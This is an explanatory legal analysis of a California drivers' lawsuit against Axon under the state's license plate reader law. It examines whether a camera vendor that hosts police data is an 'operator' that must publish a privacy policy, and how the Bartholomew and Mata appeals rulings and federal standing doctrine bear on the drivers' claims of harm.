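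If Axon posted a complete policy now, the drivers would have less need for a court order requiring one, but the new policy wouldn't change what was on the website when the cameras recorded them. McGuireWoods notes that the law also doesn't require plaintiffs to give a business notice and a chance to fix the problem before they sue.

### Audits and guidance from the state

Police departments have struggled to comply with this law from early on. In 2019, a legislative committee asked the California State Auditor to examine how police use plate readers, and the auditor reported on four agencies in February 2020. The Los Angeles Police Department had no plate reader policy. The other three had policies that lacked required items, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1013* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. None of the three properly explained who had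 access to the system or how the agency would monitor compliance with privacy laws.

The auditor also found that agencies had shared images widely without considering whether the recipients had a right to them and a need for them. Some systems held names, addresses, dates of birth and criminal charges as well as plates. Los Angeles had stored 320 million images, and 99.9% of them showed vehicles that weren't on a hotlist at the time. An agency could still have a lawful reason to keep such images.

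The policy requirement was more than four years old when the auditor reported. If the Los Angeles police had missed it, Axon could have overlooked it too, or assumed that it applied only to the police. Such a mistake might matter if the drivers accuse Axon of breaking the law deliberately, but it wouldn't excuse having no policy.

In 2023, civil liberties groups used public records requests to identify 71 California agencies that had broken the rule against sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies, LAist reported. On October 27, Attorney General Rob Bonta then sent guidance to every state and local police agency, advising them that federal and out-of-state bodies are not public agencies under the law.

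The bulletin also ruled out sharing plate data with "private entities," according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Response to the Office of the Attorney General’s Information Bulletin* (2024), a letter praising the bulletin. Together with the hosting exception, this would let Axon store plate data for the police but not receive it for its own purposes. An Attorney General's guidance doesn't bind courts, though judges may find it persuasive.

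### The El Cajon case

El Cajon, a city near San Diego, kept sharing its Flock data with police in other states after the bulletin. California Attorney General Bonta's office sent the city's police department a letter in August 2024 and spoke to the city attorney by phone in June 2025. The office wrote again in August 2025 and asked the city to confirm by September 12 that it would stop sharing the data. Bonta's office says the city didn't respond, and Bonta sued on October 3, 2025.

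CalMatters (2025) reported that Bonta accused the city's police of sharing data with agencies in more than two dozen states. By January, more than 100 agencies outside California had access. The city's cameras had detected more than 682,000 vehicles in the previous 30 days. Bonta wants the court to declare that the law prohibits sharing data with federal and out-of-state agencies, and to order the city to stop.

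The dispute is over the meaning of "public agency." Bonta's office writes that El Cajon agrees it may not share plate reader data with federal agencies but maintains that it can share with police in other states. The city attorney of Escondido, another city in the area, also said in 2022 that the term included police in other states, inewsource (2025) reported, but Escondido later changed its practice.

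The wording gives El Cajon's reading some support. The law's definition of a public agency covers "any city" and "county" without adding "in California," and a sheriff's office in Tennessee is an agency of a county. Bonta's best reply is that the law also requires public agencies to hold a public comment session before they start using plate readers. California can't order a county in Tennessee to do that, so the term presumably refers only to California agencies.

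Bonta also points to the drafting history. SB 34 originally defined a public agency as "every state agency and every local agency," and the legislature changed this to refer to "the state," which he takes to mean California. His argument from a 2025 bill that would have confirmed his interpretation is his weakest, because the governor vetoed the bill. El Cajon could also reply that lawmakers had no need to add a rule that already existed.

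The court scheduled a hearing for February 19, 2026. On October 21, *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta* (Coffey, 2026) described the case as still in court, and two searches found no ruling. If Bonta wins, the decision would strengthen claims that sharing with other states is unlawful, but it wouldn't settle whether Axon had to publish a policy.

Bonta's office has contacted 18 law enforcement agencies about possible or known violations since June 2024, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026). The state's audit, guidance and lawsuit also concerned the police, so the judge in the Axon case can learn little from them about what a supplier has to publish.

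### Attempts to change the law

California lawmakers have tried and failed to tighten the rules five times since 2022. In 2025 they passed SB 274, a bill by Senator Sabrina Cervantes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 1, two days before Bonta sued El Cajon. The legislature let the veto stand on March 2, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB274*. CalMatters reported that Newsom objected partly because police would have had to delete plate data after 60 days. Bonta attributes the veto to the bill's cost in his brief. Both accounts could be right, since the bill would also have required the Attorney General to carry out audits.

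Cervantes tried again in 2026 with SB 1013, which passed the state senate 28 to 9. The June version would have required police to delete reads after 30 days unless they matched an authorized hotlist or belonged to an active investigation or criminal case. It would also have required a valid case number for every search, except in certain state task forces. From January 1, 2027, it would have required new contracts with plate reader companies to rule out default access to any national database, and it would have closed agencies' reads to other agencies by default. Axon's default settings, as Fields describes them, would already meet that last requirement.

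Nearly 40 law enforcement agencies and police unions opposed the bill, arguing that old plate data helps solve cold cases and find missing people. Cervantes later replaced the deletion rule with a milder one that would have required police to archive most reads after 60 days and get a warrant to search the archive. According to *Automated License Plate Recognition Reform*, from the Office of Senator Cervantes, officers would also have had to give a more specific reason for each search than "investigation."

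Despite these changes, the Assembly's majority leader stopped SB 1013 before a floor vote on August 31, the last day of the session, so none of its rules will take effect in January. Cervantes plans to introduce another bill in 2027. Even if that bill passes, it would probably apply only to later conduct, so the judge in the Axon case would use the 2015 law for the records the drivers are suing over.

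## Does the law bind the company, or only the police who use its cameras?

Only operators and end-users have to publish a policy. If Axon is neither, the drivers' main claim fails. No court seems to have decided whether a company that sells plate readers to the police and hosts their records is an operator. For now, the best guides are the statute's wording and cases about other kinds of companies.

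### The definitions

Section 1798.90.5 defines an ALPR operator as a person that "operates" a plate reader system, and an ALPR end-user as a person that "accesses or uses" one. A "person" can be an individual, a company or a public agency, so Axon and a police department could each be an operator or an end-user. The law doesn't define "operates."

The law defines the system as a "searchable computerized database" that results from combining "mobile or fixed cameras" with algorithms that turn pictures of plates into computer-readable data. An operator therefore operates the database, not the camera. *Reading the Fine Print*, an alert from Manatt, a law firm that advises businesses, describes the law as covering any public or private entity that operates such a database. The law sets no minimum size, and McGuireWoods includes businesses with a single camera in its warning.

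The definition of an operator excludes only transportation agencies that a separate law on toll records covers. The definition of an end-user has the same exception and two more, which CounselStack reproduces. One is for financial institutions under federal privacy rules, and the other is for anyone, except a law enforcement agency, who may receive information as a "permissible use" under the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, the federal law on motor vehicle records.

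That last exception could help Axon, because the federal act's permissible uses include use by a private company acting on behalf of a government agency. If Axon's staff open a police database to fix a fault, Axon could argue that they are acting for the police and that the company is therefore not an end-user. But the exception doesn't apply to operators, so the drivers have a good reason to call Axon an operator instead.

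### The drivers' reading

The drivers can begin their argument with the word "database." Axon's systems do most of the technical work, from reading the plates to deleting expired records, and a police department that logs in and types a plate number does none of it. If operating a system means keeping it running, Axon operates the database more than anyone else.

The exceptions support this reading. Lawmakers explicitly excluded toll agencies from the definition of an operator. They also knew that outside companies might host plate data, because they specified in the section on public agencies that hosting doesn't count as sharing. But they didn't use the same bill to exempt hosts from that definition.

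The drivers can also make a fairly weak argument from the law's two categories, operator and end-user. If a police department that searches its own records is the operator, it is also an end-user, and it has two nearly identical sets of duties. It seems tidier for the company to be the operator and the police to be the end-users, and Gibbs Mura's *Class Action Complaint*, the original complaint against Flock from February, divides the roles this way. The argument is weak because the end-user category would still have a purpose if only the police were operators. It would cover an officer who searches another city's database, or a repossession company that pays for access to a private one.

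A better argument is that some of the duties make little sense unless they bind the company. An operator has to secure the data and log every search. A small police department can choose strong passwords and train its officers, but it can't inspect or repair Axon's servers. If the law doesn't bind Axon, the department has to rely on its contract with the company to keep those servers secure, and drivers have no claim against Axon under the security section, even though only Axon can do that work.

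The purpose of the law supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. A state senate committee's analysis of the 2015 bill, which Gibbs Mura quotes, warned that people don't always know when a plate reader is recording them, and that even a parked car can be scanned. A policy from Axon would help inform drivers, but so would one from the police department, where a driver is more likely to look first.

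### Axon's reading

Axon can argue that operating a system means deciding what it does. The police department picks the intersections and makes most of the other choices, including the hotlists and the retention period, and its officers run the searches. By the same reasoning, a software company that hosts a hospital's medical records doesn't run the hospital's records department, even if its engineers maintain the servers.

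The statute uses the word in this sense. Section 1798.90.55 requires an agency that "operates or intends to operate" a plate reader system to hold a public hearing. It also covers outside hosting, so lawmakers apparently expected that a department could operate a system while a company stored its data. This is probably Axon's best textual argument. The drivers can reply that even if the police are operators, Axon can be one too.

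Axon can also argue that the drivers' reading would cover too many companies. It stores some of its customers' data through subcontractors. If hosting a database counts as operating it, a company that rents servers to Axon may have to publish a policy for a plate reader system it knows nothing about. A judge could avoid this by requiring more than storage, such as running the plate reading software and controlling who has access. Axon would still meet that test, but a general cloud company wouldn't.

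The contents of the policy give Axon another argument. An operator must state the authorized purposes, the sharing rules and the retention period, but Axon says each agency decides these. Axon could say little about them in a single policy except that they vary. The drivers answer that Axon has information of its own to disclose. Its contract lets it use customers' data in certain ways, and some of its employees can access the data. A police department may not know those details well enough to publish them.

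Then there is ownership. Police departments have relied on Flock's contracts to say that camera footage belongs to them, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, a digital rights group. In Washington State, however, officials who wanted to keep plate images from the public argued that images on Flock's servers which no officer had looked at had nothing to do with government business. A judge rejected that in November 2025, Fox News reported, and held that the images were the cities' public records. (The man who had asked for them got nothing, because the system had deleted them after 30 days.)

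That ruling would help Axon because it treats data on a supplier's servers as the government's own, but it interprets another state's public records law. California's definition of an operator doesn't mention ownership, so Axon could be an operator even if the government owns the data, just as a bank operates a vault whose safe deposit boxes hold its customers' property.

Axon's description of itself as a "processor" also doesn't settle whether California's plate reader law binds the company, because that law has no such category. The term comes from data protection laws such as the European Union's, which separate the body that decides how to use personal data from the one that handles it on instructions.

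Based on the wording alone, the drivers seem to have a slightly better argument that Axon is an operator, mainly because the law defines the system as a database and doesn't exempt hosts. Axon is more persuasive in arguing that lawmakers wrote much of the policy requirement with the police in mind. A judge could accept both arguments, because the law doesn't limit a database to one operator. The police department and Axon could each have to publish a policy covering its own part of the work.

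### The Flock litigation

The court hearing the merged Flock suits, *In re: Flock Group Inc. Automated License Plate Reader Litigation* (No. 3:26-cv-02375), may be the first to answer the question. In one of those suits, Daniel Javorsky and Anthony Mayor sued Flock in San Francisco Superior Court in February. By April the case was in federal court, and Gibbs Mura's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) listed ten plaintiffs, from San Francisco to El Cajon.

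The complaint has five counts: violation of the plate reader law, negligence, invasion of privacy under the California Constitution, intrusion upon seclusion (highly offensive prying into someone's private affairs) and violations of the Unfair Competition Law. The first count depends most directly on whether Flock is an operator. A company that isn't one could still be negligent or invade somebody's privacy, but the drivers could no longer use the statute's specific duties to measure what it should have done.

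The complaint alleges that Flock "manufactures, owns, and operates" the cameras and controls the data warehouses and applications through which customers search. It cites a page on Flock's website titled "Why can't I buy Flock Safety cameras?" Axon's customers do buy their cameras, so Axon is in a somewhat better position, but that difference shouldn't decide the case if the database is what counts.

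According to the complaint, agencies outside California searched the San Francisco police database more than 1.6 million times between August 2024 and February 2025. Agencies in 48 other states allegedly searched the database in Los Altos, a small city in Silicon Valley, more than a million times in 2024 and 2025. These figures indicate the scale of the alleged sharing, but not who was responsible for it.

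Two other allegations bear more directly on whether Flock's customers controlled the system. Police in Mountain View reportedly found that a nationwide search tool had been "enabled without MVPD's permission or knowledge." In Los Altos, at least one federal agency allegedly searched the database after the police had set it to block federal and out-of-state access. If the plaintiffs prove these allegations, Flock will have difficulty arguing that its customers were in control.

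Flock's public defense is nearly the same as Axon's. In an email that the Palo Alto police received on February 3, Flock Safety (2026) called it a "bedrock principle" that customers "own and control the data." The complaint also cites an interview in which Flock's chief executive reportedly said the company had built a product that lets communities add safeguards. The plaintiffs call this blaming the customers. Flock made these statements publicly and may make other arguments in court.

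The same email describes upgrades Flock made to the sharing settings between March and June 2025. *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE* (Richards, 2026) reports that Flock also says it switched off the national lookup tool for California agencies that year. Flock says its customers are in charge, and they may choose among the settings, but Flock evidently decides which settings exist and could change them for a whole state at once.

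Axon has a similar problem. Fields told the Kentucky legislators that federal accounts can't take part in sharing between agencies. This should help Axon against any claim that it let federal agents in. But as Fields describes it, Axon sets this rule rather than leaving the choice to each police department. The drivers could cite that as evidence that Axon helps decide who may search the database.

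On June 25, Judge Vince Chhabria appointed two lawyers from Bursor & Fisher as interim co-lead counsel, Bursor & Fisher (2026) announced. Edelson will lead the case with them. Gibbs Mura and Hausfeld had objected, but Chhabria preferred Bursor & Fisher and Edelson for their experience with plate reader cases, according to Daily Journal's *Judge picks Bursor, Edelson to lead Flock privacy litigation* (2026). The new lead lawyers can change the claims that Gibbs Mura drafted.

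Bursor & Fisher says the Flock case is about sharing millions of drivers' information with federal and out-of-state police "without a compliant privacy policy." The firm calls Flock both a vendor and an operator, so the case raises the same question as the Axon suit, whether a supplier to the police needs its own policy. Flock has good reason to contest the point. As of early December 2026, the case appears to be pending, with no known ruling on a motion to dismiss.

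Flock had faced 23 federal lawsuits by August, according to Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground Over Flock Safety's License Plate Camera*. On November 25, Javorsky and four other drivers, represented by Gibbs Mura, sued Flock in state court, in Alameda County Superior Court (No. 26CV224329). Richards doesn't explain why they filed separately. They may have done so because Gibbs Mura had lost its bid to lead the federal case.

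The new complaint divides the plate reader claim into three counts, on security, the privacy policy and search records. It also repeats the four other kinds of claim. Some of its allegations concern Flock's own conduct. Flock allegedly gave the US Border Patrol an account under a May 2025 agreement, after telling police customers that it held no federal contracts. The drivers also fault Flock for not requiring a second proof of identity at login until August 2026.

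Another allegation fits Flock's defense better. In April 2025, the California Highway Patrol allegedly ran a search on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement that reached the databases of 845 California agencies. The Highway Patrol is a California agency, so the software would have processed this as an ordinary search by an authorized user. If the search was unlawful, the officer who ran it seems more to blame than Flock, unless Flock knew about such searches and could have stopped them.

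Federal judges follow the California Supreme Court, and usually the state's appeals courts, on what a California statute means. An appeals court decision in the Alameda case could therefore count for more than a ruling by Chhabria, but it would probably take years.

### The other defendants

Courts have already treated one private company in the plate reader business as an operator. In July 2026, a California appeals court ruled for Digital Recognition Network (DRN) in *Mata v. Digital Recognition Network*. Katten's *ALPR Update Recent Developments in ALPR Standing* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls DRN an operator. It says the court based its decision on whether the driver had suffered harm and didn't decide whether DRN had broken the law. DRN's own policy describes the system as "operated by the company," so there was probably little dispute that DRN was an operator.

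According to FindLaw, the defendant, DRN, maintains its own network of cameras, and the data goes mainly to private investigators in the repossession business. DRN gathers the records as its own product and sells access to them. California Courts Newsroom's *San Diego appeals court finds license plate data collection alone not harm* (2026) calls DRN "a company that supplies plate readers," which makes it sound more like Axon than it is. The case is good evidence that a private company can be an operator while other people do the searching, but much weaker evidence about a company that stores records for the police.

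EFF's *Privacy Harm Is Harm* notes that DRN belongs to Motorola Solutions. Motorola also owns Vigilant, which supplies plate readers to the police and is the closest comparison to Axon among these companies apart from Flock. Gibbs Mura describes its suit against Motorola and Vigilant as ongoing. Vigilant published a usage and privacy policy years before the suit, which makes it awkward for Motorola to argue that the law doesn't apply to it. Motorola could still say that Vigilant published the policy out of caution, or only for the data Vigilant collects itself.

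No response from Motorola to the July suit has come to light, so DRN's defenses in *Mata* are the best available guide to what Motorola might argue. In *Tentative Ruling*, San Diego trial judge Wohlfeil (2024) records DRN's position that the law doesn't prohibit collecting or storing plate data. DRN also argued that its system was secure and had never been breached, and that nobody had been harmed. A company can make all of these arguments even if it is an operator, so Axon could make similar ones if it lost on that definition.

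Motive Technologies sells dashboard cameras and software to companies with fleets of vehicles. In July 2026, drivers sued it in a California federal court, accusing it of secretly running a license plate surveillance network "on a massive scale" through its AI software, according to Law360's *Tech Co.'s 'Mass Surveillance' Tracks U.S. Drivers, Suit Says*. If that is true, Motive's customers bought cameras to manage their trucks and could hardly be the operators of a plate database that Motive built without their knowledge, whereas Axon's customers buy plate readers for that purpose.

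Home Depot is a customer that uses plate readers at its stores, so a suit against it depends on the customer having duties under the law. Manatt lists parking operators, malls, grocery chains, hotels and residential communities among the other businesses that drivers have sued. The defendant in *Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts* was the garage business. These suits give Axon some support, because they rest on the premise that whoever puts the cameras on its property and uses the results can be responsible for the policy.

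Lawsuits against customers don't show that the customer is the only one responsible. A store and the company that hosts its plate data could both be operators, just as a police department and Axon could. Plaintiffs' lawyers have sued suppliers in some cases and customers in others. Those choices reflect whom the lawyers think they can win against, but they don't settle who counts as an operator. No ruling on who operates the system has come to light for Motive, Home Depot, Flock or Motorola.

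### Which facts about Axon matter most

If the judge decides that control over the database makes a company an operator, the dispute will move from the statute to Axon's actual practices. The contracts and Fields's testimony give only part of the picture. These are the facts most likely to matter:

| Fact in dispute | Would favor the drivers | Would favor Axon |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing settings | Axon's staff changed them, or could do so, without asking the agency | Only the agency could change them |
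| Retention | Most agencies simply kept a period that Axon had suggested | Agencies chose their own periods |
| Employee access | Axon's staff opened plate records routinely | They did so only when an agency asked for help |
| Axon's own uses | Axon used plate data for purposes beyond serving the agency | It used only the half-plates from its improvement program, or nothing |
| Structure | One Axon-run database held many agencies' records | Each agency had a separate database |

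The sharing settings and the employee access seem the most important, because the audit logs should show both. Axon would also find them the hardest to explain away. A log entry showing that an Axon employee had opened a California police department's records without a request would make the company look much less like a mere supplier. Fields's account would become much more convincing if years of logs contained no such entry.

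Retention is less clear-cut. Many customers of any software company keep the suggested settings, and that doesn't normally make the decision the company's. The case for treating it as Axon's decision would be stronger if a department had never discussed the retention period and Axon's setup staff had entered a number.

If each department has a separate database, each database may count as a separate "system" under the law, and the judge would have to ask who operates each one. Axon's role could still be the same in all of them, but a department that had negotiated unusual terms might need separate treatment, which would make it harder to decide the question once for the whole state.

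Little of this evidence will be available when the judge rules on a motion to dismiss, but public descriptions of Axon's software probably give the drivers enough to defeat that motion. Axon could still win early if the judge reads "operates" to cover only the body that directs the cameras' use. Otherwise, the question will more likely wait until the two sides have exchanged documents.

### Fixed cameras and patrol cars

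The statute covers "mobile or fixed cameras," so Axon can't argue that the law leaves out Fleet 3, its system for patrol cars. The court in *Mata* applied the plate reader law without difficulty to DRN's database, which comes from scans by vehicles with cameras, according to CURepossession's *California Appeals Court Hands Major Victory to DRN in Landmark LPR Case* (2026), an article on a repossession trade site.

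The facts could still differ between patrol-car cameras and fixed ones. An officer driving a car with a Fleet 3 camera decides from minute to minute which streets it covers. A fixed Outpost or Lightpost camera works unattended for months, and Axon may have helped install it. If a judge thought that operating the system meant controlling the cameras, Axon would have a better defense for Fleet 3 than for the fixed cameras. That would matter for the early part of the proposed class period, when most of Axon's plate records in California probably came from patrol cars.

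If the database determines who the operator is, the type of camera shouldn't make much difference. Outpost and Fleet 3 reads stored in the same database have the same operator. The operators could differ if Axon stored the reads in separate systems with different access rules. Lightpost is slightly different because another company's software currently reads the plates. Axon would have a slightly weaker connection to that step, but not to the storage and searching that follow.

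### Could Axon be liable without being an operator?

The drivers may have another way to hold Axon liable. The section on private lawsuits, as Katten quotes it, lets a person harmed by a violation sue "a person who knowingly caused the harm," and it doesn't limit the defendant to operators and end-users. The drivers could argue that a police department broke the law and that Axon knowingly caused the harm, for example by activating cameras for a department it knew had no policy.

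No known decision applies the section to a supplier in this way, and such a case would be harder to prove. The drivers would have to show a violation by a particular department, connect Axon to the harm, and offer evidence of what Axon knew. In *Navarro v. Data*, a 2022 case that Katten cites, a federal court in California required both a knowing violation and actual harm. Selling cameras to a department that later broke the rules probably wouldn't be enough.

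This route would also make the case smaller, because a claim that Axon helped a police department break the law applies only where the department broke it. Drivers would have no such claim where the department had a complete policy and proper logs. The claim that Axon needed its own policy applies in every California city where Axon holds plate records. The word "knowingly" applies to that claim too, so Axon could argue that it honestly believed the duty belonged to its customers. That argument would be weaker for any period after a court had ruled against a company in the same position, but no court is known to have done so yet.

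## Can drivers sue when no misuse of their own data is shown?

Published accounts of the Axon suit don't mention anyone stalking the plaintiffs, stealing their data or even looking up their plates. So even if Axon is an operator and broke the law, the drivers still have to show that the violation harmed them. Two California appeals courts addressed that problem in 2026 but reasoned very differently. Federal courts also have their own test for injury, and a state court's view of harm doesn't settle whether the drivers meet it.

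### What the statute says about harm and knowledge

Section 1798.90.54 lets "an individual who has been harmed by a violation" sue "a person who knowingly caused the harm," as Katten quotes it. The driver has to prove the violation, the harm it caused and the defendant's knowledge. A court may award at least $2,500, according to McGuireWoods, even if the driver's actual loss was smaller, so whether the driver was harmed at all matters a great deal to defendants.

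The law doesn't define "harmed," but it gives three examples: unauthorized access to plate data, unauthorized use of it, and a breach of the system's security. None of them requires the driver to lose money. If an officer looks up an ex-partner's car out of jealousy, the ex-partner seems to have a claim even if the officer does nothing with the result. All three involve data that a camera has already collected, but the list is open-ended ("including, but not limited to"), so the text doesn't settle whether collection alone can be a harm.

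The examples come right after the word "violation", so they could be examples of violations rather than of harms. That would help the drivers a little, because nothing in the statute would then indicate how serious a harm has to be.

The word "knowingly" is also open to dispute. Axon would like it to mean that a company must know it is breaking the law, and the federal court in *Navarro* came close to that when it required a "knowing violation." But the statute refers to knowingly causing the harm, which people can do while misunderstanding the law. California's Penal Code defines "knowingly" as awareness of the facts, not of their illegality, though that definition doesn't govern a civil statute. If a judge used it anyway, the drivers would only have to show that Axon knew that its systems were processing Californians' plates and that it had posted no policy. If Axon in fact posted no policy,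 it could hardly deny knowing either.

### The parking garage case

*Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts* concerned a much smaller system than Axon's. A parking garage's camera read the license plate of a customer, Bartholomew, and the number appeared on a kiosk screen as he drove out, according to 860 AM The Answer's *License plate scans could rev up class actions vs CA parking garages*. He sued the operator, Parking Concepts, alleging that it had illegally collected his plate number and put it in a database. He said the company had no public policy on how it handled such data.

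Parking Concepts replied that it didn't run a plate reader system, because it didn't keep the data in a searchable database. It also said Bartholomew couldn't show any harm, since the company hadn't mishandled his plate number or shared it with anyone. Judge Ethan Schulman of San Francisco Superior Court dismissed the suit. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *No Policy, No Problem*, Schulman concluded that Bartholomew hadn't alleged harm, which the claim required.

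On February 5, 2026, the First District Court of Appeal reversed that decision in part. It held that the garage's cameras, as Bartholomew described them, qualified as a plate reader system. It also rejected the company's argument that harm requires misuse or a measurable loss.

The court started from the law's few restrictions on private operators, which have "wide leeway" in what they do with plate data, as Manatt quotes the opinion. In return, the court said, drivers have a "right to know" which entities collect their plate data and how they use and maintain it, according to the extract in LexBlog's *Automated License Plate Recognition ALPR Technology* (2026). An operator that collects plates without publishing a policy denies that information to every driver it records. On this view, drivers are harmed once the company has collected and kept their data without a public policy, even if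 no one ever misuses it.

The court still required "harm beyond a mere statutory violation." A gap in an operator's access log, for instance, probably wouldn't be enough by itself, because drivers have no right to read the log. The court modified its opinion when it denied a rehearing on February 27. Flock Safety's *California SB34*, a blog post for businesses that use plate readers, says the change made clear that the court hadn't decided whether an incomplete policy causes the same harm. Flock has an interest in a narrow reading, but the footnote, which Katten quotes, does leave that question open.

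Axon could use this footnote to argue that its contract, Kentucky testimony and technical documents amount to an incomplete policy rather than none. That would distinguish its case from the facts of *Bartholomew*, but the argument looks weak for documents that Axon never presented as a policy.

*Bartholomew* was also decided at the pleading stage, so the ruling let Bartholomew continue his case but didn't award him anything. Parking Concepts could still prove that it had a policy or that nobody could search its data. The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision on May 13, and it remains in force.

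### The case against DRN

The other ruling came from a much older suit. Guillermo Mata sued DRN in San Diego in 2021 with a single claim under section 1798.90.54. DRN's customers included marketers and insurers as well as repossession agencies, according to Kundu's *Class action suit filed over license plate data*. Mata used DRN's own statements about its technology to argue that plate reads with times and coordinates could reveal where a car had traveled. O'Neal notes in *When “Creepy” Is Not Enough* that Mata didn't claim a traditional injury. Instead, Mata said DRN had harmed him by collecting and using his information without notice or consent.

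The case went well for him at first. A judge certified the class in September 2023. It included people whose plates DRN had read at least 15 times since June 2017 (Styf, 2024). That threshold presumably excluded drivers whose movements DRN could hardly have traced. Trellis' *California Class Action Alert* put the class at 23 million Californians and said the case was the first class action over location privacy to head for a jury trial in the state. The trial was due to start on May 17, 2024.

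Instead, Judge Joel Wohlfeil granted summary judgment to DRN, meaning that the evidence left nothing for a trial to decide. The trial court found that Mata had "not sustained any physical, mental, or monetary injury." It isn't clear whether the class was still certified by then. Manatt and O'Neal both describe it as something Mata only sought, so the judge may have decertified it.

Civil liberties groups supported the appeal. ACLU of Northern California's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), which EFF and others joined, argued that collecting the data was itself the initial harm. According to O'Neal's summary, the groups cited studies in which surveillance discouraged lawful activity, and cases in which police officers had used plate readers against former partners. Those cases are good evidence that such databases are dangerous, but they are less useful for showing what happened to Mata, because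 nobody had used DRN's database against him.

The Fourth District Court of Appeal ruled for DRN on July 20, 2026, in a published opinion that California Courts Newsroom's *Plaintiffs Must Show Actual Harm Under California's License Plate Scanner Law* (2026) describes as unanimous. Manatt reports that nobody had breached or misused the plaintiff's data, and that only his own lawyers had looked at it, with his permission. He had suffered no stalking, identity theft or financial loss. He hadn't visited DRN's website to read its policy before he sued.

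The judges read the words "harmed by a violation" to require both a violation and a harm, because "harmed" would add nothing if every violation counted as a harm. They treated the statute's three examples as examples of harm and noted that all three describe actual rather than abstract injuries. In their view, the $2,500 minimum confirms that a harm needn't be measurable in dollars, but there still has to be one. They called the fear of surveillance "understandable" but held that Mata's own belief that DRN had invaded his privacy wasn't enough.

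The court also doubted that an operator violates the policy requirement by posting a complete policy it doesn't sincerely mean, though the court didn't need to decide the point.

On September 10, the ACLU's northern California and San Diego affiliates and EFF urged the California Supreme Court to take Mata's case (King, 2026, *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm*). They argued that the appeals court had added a requirement of "actual harm" to a law meant to protect people from mass collection itself.

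The California Supreme Court normally has 60 days to act on such a request and can take 30 more, so it has probably decided by now, but no report of the outcome has turned up. GMSR's *California Supreme Court Watch* (2026) doesn't list the case among the court's actions from October 14 to November 10, but that list is incomplete. If the court took the case, its decision could also settle what "harmed" means in the Axon lawsuit.

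### Can the two rulings be reconciled?

The two outcomes are consistent because one company had no policy and the other had a complete one. The judges in *Mata* relied on that difference, according to McGuireWoods' *California Court Rules Automated License Plate Recognition Law Requires Actual Harm* (2026). On this narrow reading, a missing policy is a harm, but a driver suing an operator that has a policy must show something more. Coblentz Patch Duffy & Bass describe the *Mata* holding similarly.

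| | *Bartholomew* | *Mata* | Axon suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | None, as alleged | Complete policy on the website since 2015 | None, as alleged |
| Harm claimed | Loss of the right to know | Collection as an invasion of privacy | Not clear from published accounts |
| Misuse of the plaintiff's data | Not shown | None, on undisputed facts | None reported |
| Stage of the ruling | Allegations assumed true | Evidence reviewed | No ruling yet |
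| Result | Driver could proceed | Driver lost | Pending |

The Axon suit looks much more like *Bartholomew* on the point that separated the two cases. If a judge follows the narrow reading, the drivers can meet the harm requirement by alleging that Axon recorded them without publishing a policy.

The two courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. The First District reasoned that a driver loses something when the operator doesn't publish its policy, whether or not the driver would have read it. The judges in *Mata* openly doubted this. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *From “Right to Know” To “Show Me The Harm”* points out that one appeals court can't overrule another, so lawyers can cite either decision. A judge persuaded by *Mata* could find that losing only the chance to read a web page is too abstract an injury to sue over.

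California trial judges may choose between conflicting appeals court decisions, but a federal judge applying California law has to predict how the California Supreme Court would rule. That court's denial of review in *Bartholomew* is only weak evidence, since it turns down most requests and does so without ruling on the merits. The Axon judge could therefore follow either *Bartholomew* or *Mata*, though *Mata* would have to be extended somewhat to defeat a claim based on the lack of a policy.

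The drivers might also meet *Mata*'s stricter standard. The statute lists unauthorized use as an example of harm, and the drivers could argue that no use was authorized without a policy. Axon's software compares each plate with hotlists, so it uses every driver's data at least once, even if no officer looks at the record.

That argument is weak where the police department had its own policy, and a judge might well read "unauthorized use" to mean something like snooping. The drivers would have a much stronger case if a search log showed that someone had looked up a named plaintiff without a good reason.

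### Does a missing web page injure anyone?

If Axon had posted a complete policy in 2023, the cameras would still have read the same plates, and the records would have gone to the same databases. The law lets operators set long retention periods as long as they disclose them, so Axon would not have had to delete any record sooner. Most drivers would never have read the policy. It is hard to see how the lack of a complete policy harmed them, and it seems odd to award each of them at least $2,500 for it.

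This is a strong objection. Even someone who is very worried about being tracked can agree that a web page wouldn't have prevented it.

The best argument for letting drivers sue is that they have few other ways to check on the tracking. They can't see the records or the access logs, and they often don't notice the cameras. They can learn from a published policy who is responsible, how long the operator keeps the data and how it corrects errors. With that information, a driver could complain to the right office, press the city council for a shorter retention period, or notice that a company was breaking its own rules. Because the law puts so few limits on private operators, drivers lose most of their protection without this disclosure.

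If drivers must prove misuse before they can sue, the law will also give the most protection to operators that keep the worst records. A company that publishes nothing and keeps no log of searches leaves plaintiffs very little evidence to find. The legislature is unlikely to have wanted that result, which is a good reason to allow some claims without proof of misuse.

The answer is less persuasive for police cameras than for a private garage, because drivers can get some information from the public hearing, the department's own policy and public records requests. A policy from Axon would be one source among several, though probably the best one on Axon's own access to the data.

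The answer explains well why a legislature might let drivers sue over a missing policy, but it does less to show that any particular driver lost something. That gap may not matter under the California statute, because the legislature can decide which harms its own law covers, but it matters a great deal in federal court.

The named plaintiffs could strengthen their position by showing that one of them looked for Axon's policy before suing, found nothing, and so couldn't ask for a correction or drive another route. The missing page would then have had a consequence. The published accounts don't mention anything like this, though the complaint might.

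### The separate test in federal court

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to hearing "cases" and "controversies." The Supreme Court has interpreted this to mean that plaintiffs need standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. State law can't remove this requirement in federal court, even if a state legislature creates a right to sue or a state appeals court calls something a harm.

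The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after a TransUnion credit report wrongly suggested that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files had the same kind of alert. TransUnion had sent the files of 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court held that these people had standing. The other 6,332 didn't have standing to seek damages for the false alerts, because the misleading information had stayed in the company's files. The Court compared this to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer.

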